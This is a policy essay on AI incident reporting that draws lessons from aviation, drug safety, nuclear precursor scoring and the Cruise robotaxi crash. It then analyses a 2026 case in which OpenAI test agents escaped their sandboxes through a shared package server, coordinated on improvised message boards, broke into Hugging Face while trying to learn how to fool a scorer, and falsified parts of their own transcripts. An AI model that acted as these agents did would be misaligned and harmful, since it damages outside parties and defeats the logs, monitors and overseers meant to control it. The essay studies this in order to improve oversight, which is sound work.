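Knowing the outcome also makes a warning look clearer than it was. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events. Those he told the ending judged it to have been more likely than the others did, and they were largely unaware that the knowledge had influenced them. TWA's 1970 letter stands out today, but nobody has had reason to reread most of what else reached the FAA that year. United's staff investigated a real near miss and found that their own pilots read the chart correctly. They were wrong to stop there, but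 their conclusion was not absurd in October 1974. To judge whether the FAA should have acted, one would need to know how many equally alarming letters it received about problems that never hurt anyone.

Some crises produced no law. In February 2008 sugar dust exploded at the Imperial Sugar refinery near Savannah, Georgia, and killed 14 workers. Two years earlier the Chemical Safety Board had counted 281 dust fires and explosions since 1980, with 119 deaths, and had urged the workplace safety regulator to write a general dust standard. The House of Representatives passed a bill afterward to require one, but the Senate never did. The regulator began work on a standard in 2009 and dropped it from its agenda in 2017. A well-documented warning, an independent investigation and many deaths therefore do not guarantee a rule.

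In 2017, hackers took personal data on about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax, which waited nearly six weeks after discovering the intrusion to tell the public. Congress responded by making credit freezes free, but it still has not passed a general federal law on when companies must disclose a breach. Equifax is an exception to the pattern suggested by SolarWinds and Colonial, in which a large cyberattack leads to a federal reporting law within a year or two.

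## How well reporting systems have worked

Several researchers have compared reporting systems across industries to advise on AI. Others, mostly in medicine and nuclear power, have measured how many events a system misses and how dangerous the reported ones were. The closest thing to a trial of incident reporting for AI has been with automated cars, where one company's reports left out the most important fact.

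### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim reviewed the literature on incident reporting and AI governance and identified seven choices that anyone designing a reporting regime has to make. They then used those choices to classify existing American systems in nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

| Choice | Options | Main trade-off |
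|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from incidents, or holding someone accountable for them | Fear of penalties discourages the candour that learning needs |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims or outsiders may report; a regulator, another agency or a private body may receive | More kinds of reporter find more incidents, but somebody has to combine their reports |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Publicity helps others avoid a safety hazard but can show attackers a security flaw |
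| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation (a hazard exposed to its surroundings), near miss or harm | Earlier stages give more to learn from, and more trivial reports |
| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandates suit serious harm; voluntary channels can reach near misses and flaws, if people use them |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Anonymity reassures reporters but makes follow-up questions difficult |
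| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Wider sharing spreads the lesson but increases companies' fear of lawsuits and competitors |

A reporting system that works well in one industry may not work in another. NASA's aviation system has collected more than two million reports, and the Federal Railroad Administration asked NASA to run a similar one for trains. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and some of those left because they thought the system ineffective. NASA ran both systems, so having a trusted, neutral agency receive the reports cannot have been enough. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be keener than the railways. Developers compete fiercely, are reluctant to share technical details, and have almost no unions, which help to run another of the Federal Aviation Administration's voluntary programmes.

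People also tend to report to whoever is closest. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81 per cent of consumers who had reported a problem with a product had told the shop or service provider, 26 per cent the manufacturer and 10 per cent a government agency. Someone whose AI travel agent books the wrong flights will probably complain to the company that sold the app, which may have built it on another company's model. Unless the app company passes the complaint on, neither the model's developer nor a regulator will hear of it.

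Wei and Heim did not weigh the costs of incident reporting against its benefits, and they set aside documentation, which includes what a report has to contain. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists four things that a reporting system must specify: which events people report, who must or may report them, who receives the information, and what the report contains. Content matters because a company can report the right event to the right agency on time and still give the agency a false picture of it.

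### Two proposals for AI

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, models a mandatory incident regime for AI on nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous biological agents. He groups AI with these fields because the worst accident in each could quickly kill thousands of people.

Under his proposal, a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing an advanced system to the public. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk of, for example, a major cyberattack or a loss of control. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in that document. Suppose a developer has claimed that its model cannot help a technically skilled amateur attack critical infrastructure, and then finds the model helping such a user with an attack on an electricity substation.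 The developer would have 24 hours from the discovery to tell a government agency, which would coordinate any emergency response. Afterwards the agency could demand access to the model and the relevant records, look for the cause, and order changes at every developer with the same weakness.

Most of what Ortega proposes has precedents. American laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes containment, even if nobody falls ill. In 2024 a nuclear plant reported that its secondary containment had not worked for eight hours, although the reactor core was not in danger. Ortega's definition also covers near misses, without requiring staff to decide whether harm "could plausibly" have followed, which is the OECD's test for a hazard. He thinks an incident team without a water systems expert on call could struggle to apply that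 test to an attack on a water treatment plant.

Ortega concedes that a developer could reduce its reportable incidents by claiming less. He suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on a few broad claims. He does not say how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim. His rules would also apply only from public release, so unless lawmakers extended them, they would miss most of what Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, which happened in tests and internal use. Neither his precedents nor Wei and Heim's cases show that such rules have reduced accidents.

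In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Dixon and Frase of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, propose using three reporting channels together. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could voluntarily report others, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would have a separate channel. All three would use the same minimum standards, to make the results comparable.

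Dixon and Frase base their argument on the gaps that each reporting channel leaves when it operates alone. Voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. In cybersecurity, the US government relied on standards and other soft rules before turning to mandates in selected fields. Transport has investigative boards that look for root causes, and they want a similar independent body for AI. Their proposal makes sense for incidents that outsiders can see. It would have helped less with Claude's false homicide tip in Philadelphia, because the police department's spam filter caught the message.

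Aviation offers some support for combining reporting channels. A study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the FAA's records include 91 per cent of airliners' collisions with birds and other animals. Most reports come through one system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports in the database and added details to another 7 per cent that someone else had also filed.

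### How many events go unreported

Few reporting systems come near 91 per cent. A bird strike is easier to recognise than a drug reaction. It is sudden and often leaves a dent, and several people may notice it. A rash that appears after someone takes a new drug may be due to an allergy, an infection or a reaction to the drug, and a doctor has to suspect the drug before reporting anything.

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Researchers in those studies searched intensively for adverse reactions, then checked how many had also reached a local, regional or national reporting system. In the median study, 94 per cent had not. The middle half of the results ran from 82 to 98 per cent, so even the better systems missed most reactions.

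Doctors often fail to report even serious drug reactions. In five studies of general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 80 per cent for serious or severe reactions, compared with 95 per cent for all reactions. In five hospital studies, the median for more serious reactions was 95 per cent, and in 19 studies of particular drugs and their known serious effects, it was 85 per cent.

These figures are old, and a median across such different studies does not give the rate for any one country. Reporting rates vary widely, even for severe reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels away. Only 4 per cent of 674 episodes over six years reached the national programme. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6 per cent of 81 patients with severe skin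 reactions.

Health professionals' knowledge and attitudes also matter. In *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) cite their 2009 review, which found both strongly related to under-reporting. For example, some doctors think that only severe reactions need a report, or worry about looking foolish if they report a mere suspicion.

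AI control incidents resemble both bird strikes and drug reactions in some ways. A developer may have a complete record of what its agent did, which is better evidence than most doctors have. But someone has to read the record and recognise that the agent broke a limit, and many of Anthropic's cases went unnoticed for weeks or months.

Under-reporting would matter less if it stayed constant, because a regulator could still follow the trend. It does not stay constant. The number of reports is the number of events multiplied by the share that people report:

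- In year one, 100 events occur and people report 6 per cent of them, which makes 6 reports.
- In year two, 50 events occur and people report 36 per cent of them, which makes 18 reports.

If a publicity campaign persuades more people to report, reports could triple even while events halve. A newspaper that saw only the reports would describe a growing crisis, and a minister might punish the agency that ran the campaign. A fall in reports can also be misread, since reports fall both when an industry becomes safer and when it becomes more secretive.

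In Ghana, reports of adverse drug reactions rose from 13 to 126 per million people between 2012 and 2018, according to *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023). People probably started reporting a larger share of reactions, since medicines there are unlikely to have become nearly ten times as dangerous in six years. The reports alone are not enough to measure how much that share grew.

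To separate the two, somebody has to look for events independently, as the researchers did in Hazell and Shakir's studies. For AI, an outside auditor could read a random sample of a developer's agent transcripts, count the incidents, and check how many the developer had reported. If the auditor found 20 incidents and the developer had reported five of them, the regulator could estimate a reporting rate of roughly 25 per cent and start to interpret the totals.

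Filed reports often lack basic facts as well. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* puts overall completeness at 30 per cent in the Canadian and US databases, 40 per cent in the British one and 51 per cent in the Danish one. It also cites an American study that checked reports for the patient's age and sex, the date and at least one medical term. All four were present in 86.2 per cent of reports sent directly by patients and health professionals, but in only 41.4 per cent of those from manufacturers. Legal duties bring in many reports (manufacturers supply an estimated 90 per cent of those in one central US database, according to Wei and Heim), but a company can meet a duty to report with a half-empty form.

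Evidence that reporting reduces harm is scarcer than evidence on how much people report. The best example in Wei and Heim's review is a 2023 study by Kesari of American laws on data breaches. Where companies had to report breaches to the state attorney general, consumers' complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 per cent on average, perhaps because companies took more care knowing that an official would hear about any breach. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this loophole. Complaints, like incident reports, are an imperfect measure because they depend on people choosing to file them, but they are closer to a measure of harm than a total such as NASA's two million reports.

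### Heinrich's ratio

Disasters are rare, so safety managers try to learn from smaller events. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the American insurer Travelers, published a ratio that people still quote: of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. If this ratio holds generally, a factory can study its harmless accidents, remove their causes, and expect proportionally fewer serious injuries.

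Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, looked for the records behind Heinrich's ratio and reported that they were no longer available, so nobody can check the figures. He also found that Heinrich changed his description of the ratio in successive editions of his book but kept the same numbers. Other data give different ratios. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18 per cent caused minor or temporary harm and less than 1 per cent caused major harm. That is between four and five harmless events for each harmful one, compared with ten in Heinrich's ratio.

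A bigger problem is that minor and major accidents often have different causes. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker found in 2007 that BP had mistaken its falling personal injury rate for a sign that its refineries were safe. Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and cuts. Preventing those would not have prevented the explosion, which happened when workers overfilled a tower with flammable liquid.

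An AI regulator could make BP's mistake. If it received 300 reports of agents submitting web forms they should have left alone, it would learn a lot about that kind of error, but perhaps very little about how an agent might disable its developer's monitoring. Some near misses do unfold in the same way as a disaster, as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 did with Three Mile Island, but they are difficult to pick out from the rest.

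### Scoring a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates how close each event came to damaging the reactor core. It set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme to do this after the Three Mile Island accident, and its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method.

Reviewers at a national laboratory first read the reports that nuclear plants must file and discard those that show none of the warning signs on a set list, such as the loss of an emergency power supply. This screening removes about 85 per cent of the reports. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 reports in 2024, and 24 remained for analysis after screening.

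Analysts then take a mathematical model of that particular plant, enter the actual failures, and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. In a greatly simplified example, a plant loses its outside power, and the core will suffer damage unless at least one of two backup generators starts. Each generator has a one in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. If one generator was already broken when the power went out, the chance of damage is one in 100. Power may return in both cases with nobody hurt, but core damage was a hundred times more likely at the plant with the broken generator.

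The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* defines two versions of the score. After a triggering event, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance of core damage given the event and any accompanying equipment failures. If equipment was broken but no triggering event occurred, they calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage while the equipment was out of action.

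An event is generally a precursor if it scores at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), though the threshold can be higher for triggering events so that routine shutdowns do not count. A precursor is "important" if it scores at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) and "significant" if it scores at least one in 1,000 (10⁻³). The NRC includes significant precursors in its reports to Congress.

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that the reactor lid had corroded. The lid held and the core was undamaged, but NRC analysts estimated the probability of core damage at 6×10⁻³, or about one in 170. They combined several faults that had existed together: cracked nozzles, the corrosion, an emergency sump that debris might have clogged, and pumps that might have failed when needed. The estimate was 6,000 times the threshold for a precursor, whereas a simple count would have given the case the same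 weight as any other report.

The scores are incomplete. Most of the plant models leave out fires and floods inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those separately. Plants also do not usually report the failure of only one of several redundant sets of equipment, so analysts can miss two overlapping faults. But the method directs attention to dangerous events even when nobody was hurt or broke a rule.

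Nobody can yet calculate such a score for loss of control of an AI system. The NRC's analysts know which outcome they want to prevent, have a model of how each plant could reach it, and can estimate from long experience how often a pump or valve fails. Experts on AI do not agree on whether loss of control has to be permanent, let alone on the steps that lead to it. Failure rates for one model may not apply to its successor a few months later. Safeguards may also fail together, for instance if a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another and both have the same blind spot. Unlike a leaking valve, an AI agent that meets an obstacle may look for a way around it, as Claude Mythos Preview did when it exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish its calculations.

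A regulator could still roughly rank near misses by asking which safeguards failed, which remained, and how long people had to intervene. Ortega's national security cases would help, because each would set out in advance why the developer believed its system was safe. The ranks would be judgements, though, and could not establish that one event was a hundred times more dangerous than another.

### Automated cars and the Cruise crash

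Automated cars resemble AI agents more closely than reactors do, because a few competing companies run complex software in public places and change it often. Wei and Heim left automated cars out of their nine industries and mention them only in a footnote, but companies have had to report the cars' crashes since 2021.

That June NHTSA, the vehicle safety regulator, issued a Standing General Order to companies that make or operate automated vehicles or cars with advanced driver assistance. Driver assistance systems can steer and brake under a driver's supervision. The order covered crashes where the system had been in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or required a tow truck, and they had to update the report ten days later. They reported less serious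 crashes of fully automated vehicles monthly. NHTSA used its existing power to demand information, so it avoided the years of rulemaking that have delayed CIRCIA.

NHTSA revised the order in August 2021, in 2023 and in 2025. The 2025 version gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes. It also stopped requiring a report on a driver-assistance crash merely because a car needed towing, and set a threshold of $1,000 in property damage for minor crashes of automated vehicles. A regulator can adjust such an order as it learns which reports it needs, but counts from before and after a change aren't directly comparable. A fall in reports after June 2025, for example, could reflect the new thresholds rather than fewer crashes.

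The first results, published in June 2022, listed 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance, 273 of them Teslas. NHTSA warned against using the numbers to compare companies because it did not know how far each company's cars had driven. Tesla's cars also send data to the company automatically, so Tesla learned of crashes that other manufacturers might never hear about. A company that is good at detecting incidents can therefore look more dangerous than one that is not. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into why many of Tesla's reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection.

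The order's hardest test came from Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and pulled the car over to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

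Cruise employees met NHTSA and California officials the next day. They planned to show the dragging by playing a video of the whole crash, but connection problems interrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's written report to NHTSA that day also omitted it. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm the company hired to investigate. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and did not find that employees had intended to deceive anyone. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

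The prosecutors' agreement included a $500,000 fine. NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5 million penalty that September, and the California Public Utilities Commission one of $112,500 in June. The three penalties total about $2.1 million, very little for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended them on 24 October 2023, Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024. The threat of losing permission to operate probably gives companies a better reason to report honestly than fines of this size do, but it also gives them a strong reason to hide a bad crash if they think they can.

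The reporting threshold, the deadline and the choice of recipient all worked, and NHTSA had a report within a day. But the report left out the dragging, the part of the crash for which Cruise's software was most clearly responsible. A human driver had caused the first collision, and a reader of the report could have concluded that the Cruise car had no time to avoid the second. The dragging revealed a defect in how the car behaved after a collision, and that November Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to correct it.

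A reporting rule for AI agents should therefore ask for everything the agent did until someone stopped it, including after the first sign of trouble. It should also require the company to correct an incomplete report and to hand over the original logs along with its summary. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. When an agent goes wrong inside its developer's network, other agencies may not know, so a regulator without the logs would have only the company's account.

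## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and its investigations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. Most public knowledge of the case comes from three accounts. Hugging Face published a forensic timeline on 27 July, and OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) came out the same day as OpenAI's report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt work for METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit organisations that study risks from advanced AI.

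### Warnings from May to July

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified vulnerability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment with no direct internet connection and no intended link to other agents. However, all the agents installed software through the same internal server, which ran a program called Artifactory.

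Agents had misused that program before. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run on 12 May needed a file it could not reach and left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some agents had used the server to reach the internet. At about that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the server as a message board and detected some of the forbidden internet access. In an unrelated experiment on 26 May, agents found Hugging Face users' login tokens online and used them to set up a repository and a small application on the platform.

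Two clearer warnings followed. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the server as a message board and a route into the wider network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents sent the server so much traffic that it failed. Responders then found that someone had administrator-level control of the server, and OpenAI's later inquiry traced that control to agents in the test. Responders rebuilt the server, blocked the route the agents had used, and told Artifactory's maker, JFrog, about the flaw. But the managers in charge of incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

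### The breach and its discovery

Within about a day, agents had found another way onto the internet and started a new message board. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them to the board. The next day agents extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems and then ran their own commands there. By OpenAI's count, they eventually ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, and they downloaded four private code repositories.

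Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, but the attack had already slowed. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. They suspect that some outside process ended the runs, so it is unclear how much further the agents would otherwise have got.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion. The company had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and was still checking whether customers' data was affected. It did not know at the time which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports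 that the company had notified law enforcement of the intrusion.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI discovered its role in the incident through a separate attack. On 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research network, where agents, some of them running on another unreleased model, were taking over internal systems. Responders began shutting down ExploitGym about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the intrusion into its systems. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, ten days after its agents first entered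 Hugging Face's production systems.

### Who investigated, and with what evidence

Hugging Face ran its own inquiry and published the result two weeks after cutting off the agents. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that outside forensic specialists helped. According to the company's description of its method, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), investigators recovered logs from an outside sandbox the agents had used as a base, matched them with Hugging Face's own records, and used a publicly available AI model to decode most of what the agents had encrypted. They reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

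That total covers the whole campaign, not only the break-in. According to the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 4,914 of the actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems, so more than a quarter of the recovered activity was preparation. Hugging Face could not investigate inside OpenAI, so its timeline relied on OpenAI's blog for the agents' escape from the test environment.

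OpenAI had the most evidence and the most reason to be careful about what it published. It investigated itself for about five weeks, and the security company CrowdStrike, which was assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers, checked its main findings. OpenAI's staff could examine security logs, the agents' transcripts and the models' training history, and its inquiry is the only one of the three that covers training. OpenAI is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, and its report does not explain why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June.

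Wijk and Cotra, both of METR, and Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed the terms of their inquiry with OpenAI on 29 July. Redwood posted the same report on its own site, with a short summary by Greenblatt (2026), so METR's and Redwood's findings count as one piece of evidence. The team took no payment, though OpenAI supplied free use of its models worth roughly $400,000. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

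OpenAI had planned for two days, and the extra visits changed what the team found. OpenAI at first supplied about 80 transcripts, and later about 285, which its staff had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team found that these covered only a minority of the agents' activity in the attack, about 30 per cent by OpenAI's own estimate. On the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, overlapping with the earlier set, from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To test the new set, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for their authors. They found the exact action that wrote 93 of them and a likely author for six more. The team learned only on this visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, so an inquiry that ended on schedule would have missed the falsification.

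Some of the transcripts ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. People could not read that much in six days, so the team gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, itself one of the two models in the attack. The model made errors that the team did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious code change with an innocent description. The team noticed no lies from the model but cannot rule them out. The team's totals and individual quotations are easier to trust than its impressions of how agents generally reasoned.

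OpenAI also limited what the team could examine and publish. The inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own network on 19 July. It also excluded the safeguards, OpenAI's response and the origins of the behaviour in training. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the inquiry. The team say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also say they considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their wording, but they stand by their conclusions.

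This investigation was more independent than a company's account of itself, but much less so than an air crash investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board decides for itself what to examine, whereas Wijk and colleagues could ask for more data but could not retrieve it themselves. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full inquiry would also examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thinks such an inquiry could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one can give the public basic facts sooner.

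### Where the accounts disagree

The biggest disagreement is about what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI describes ordinary cheating, in which the agents tried to find or steal solutions to their tasks. Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation in July, after Hugging Face published its timeline. But according to Greenblatt, agents had worked out within about four hours how to produce the correct answer for any task in the test, so they had little need to steal answers after that.

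The agents' written reasoning suggests that they broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool a scorer. They had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would study their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified vulnerability. Many had tasks that they believed nobody could solve that way, and they hoped that Hugging Face held clues to how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

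The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. The team had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, but had no time to check its work closely. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents and an interest in solutions or records of other attempts in 89. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and the solutions or records as the main motive for about 30. OpenAI's explanation is therefore incomplete rather than wrong. This matters for prevention because keeping answer keys off the internet would not stop agents that already have the answers.

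Early coverage also understated how much the agents knew about what they were doing. Fortune wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". A Hugging Face employee who worked on the timeline told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which fits the later evidence better. In the transcripts, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another noted that the attack was out of scope but wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none tried.

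The accounts also conflict over whether the agents managed to alter their records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of their set, in which an agent had made the record differ from what really happened. These were small, obvious tests, and the team found no agent that had rewritten earlier entries. OpenAI may have meant different logs, but its report does not reconcile the two claims, even though its staff had read the team's finding a week before both reports came out. This conflict needs to be resolved for any rule that relies on a developer's logs, because agents that can edit the logs can also mislead investigators.

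Other differences are smaller. OpenAI counts 14 working Hugging Face logins in the 10 July discovery, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. According to Dubach, Hugging Face dates the agents' first command with full control of an outside sandbox to 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI dates the first confirmed full access to what is probably the same sandbox to 11:34. In July OpenAI described the unnamed model in the attack as "pre-release", but by August it was calling the model a research prototype that it had never intended to release. These differences don't change the main story, and investigators with separate records give its events in the same order.

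Much of the detail, however, comes only from OpenAI.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Confirmation from outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July | Both companies' logs | Yes, from Hugging Face |
| The agents were OpenAI's | Matching credentials, server name and storage account | Partly; Hugging Face had seen the same traces, by OpenAI's account |
| The package server had an unknown flaw | OpenAI's investigation | Yes, from JFrog |
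| About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack | Transcripts and message files | No separate data; Wijk and colleagues did their own analysis of OpenAI's records |
| Training had reinforced cheating and improvised communication | OpenAI's review of training runs | No |
| Staff saw the activity on 27 June and let the test continue | OpenAI's report | No |
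| The safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have caught the attack | OpenAI's tests after the incident | No |

Willison (2026) reports JFrog's confirmation in a link post and notes that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI for several newly listed flaws. Claims that embarrass OpenAI, such as the one about 27 June, are more credible than those that favour it, because the company had little reason to invent them. But an outsider cannot tell whether the company left out other embarrassing decisions.

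### What contributed to the breach

The test gave agents a reason to cheat. The 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Some agents also had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's customers get, and agents that could work longer were more likely to join the board. Agents probably spend longer on tasks they cannot solve, so these figures do not show how much the unsolved tasks and the larger budgets each mattered.

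Training had already rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time, but the page offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and earned its reward. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack, this kind of probing became more common and improvised communication between agents became more serious. It nevertheless calls the incident an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of events. Even if the combination was rare, agents had been building message boards for two months, and several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that these models had a general tendency to do so.

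The network made escape possible. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but every agent could reach the package server, which had one. On 6 July OpenAI repaired the flaw that agents had used to gain administrator rights and added restrictions, but it left the server connected to both the agents and the internet, so the agents needed only one more flaw to escape.

OpenAI had also switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests, because they would have stopped the agents from attempting the test. Wijk and colleagues think it likely that the classifiers would have blocked many of the agents' actions. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents had the instructions and software that come with its public products. These experiments are preliminary, and nobody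 outside the company has repeated them. To measure a model's full ability, a developer has to remove some of these safeguards, so its containment has to hold without them.

By communicating, the agents turned separate attempts at cheating into one large project. They shared credentials, assigned each other work and posted tools with instructions. Some ruined their own chances on a task to collect information for the others. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent took part. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks they carried the habit over to channels it had never approved.

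Hugging Face's own weaknesses also mattered. Somebody had left its users' logins in a public dataset, and its systems for processing datasets had flaws that the agents could use. But the company detected the intrusion before OpenAI understood its own role, and a victim with poorer records might never have noticed.

OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads agents' reasoning as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. On 27 June, staff reviewed the relevant activity, identified its source and left it running. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as missing and failing to act on warnings, while OpenAI writes that, with the benefit of hindsight, early signals "could have triggered an earlier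 response". The 27 June decision may look wrong only in hindsight, since OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts its staff handled that month. Hindsight is a weaker excuse for resuming the tests on 7 July, two days after responders found that an unknown party had taken over a shared server.

### What one case can establish

This single case shows that agents can endanger other companies even when they run in separate sandboxes, with no direct internet access and no instruction to attack anyone outside the test. Before July 2026, a developer could have argued that such agents posed little danger. The case also shows the steps that led from an unsolvable task to a break-in, and developers can check their own systems for the same weakness at each step.

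The incident does not show how often agents behave this way. The 700 agents that joined the attack cannot be counted as separate cases, because they shared a server, read the same messages and followed one another's plans. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate what share of the agents in this test joined the attack, because the company launched at least tens of thousands but withheld some of the exact figures. Wijk and colleagues had also agreed not to examine whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern. One of the three investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The evidence supports calling it a major warning shot, but one incident is not enough to predict how many warnings will come before something worse.

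The record also cannot show that a particular rule would have prevented the breach. If OpenAI had been required to report the server compromise to a regulator within 72 hours of finding it on the evening of 5 July, the report would have been due on the evening of 8 July, about two and a half days before agents extracted data from Hugging Face. It would probably have described a compromised package server that the company believed it had repaired, because the managers handling the incident did not yet understand the message board. The regulator might have asked what the agents were doing there and insisted on a pause, or it might have been too busy to do more than file the report.

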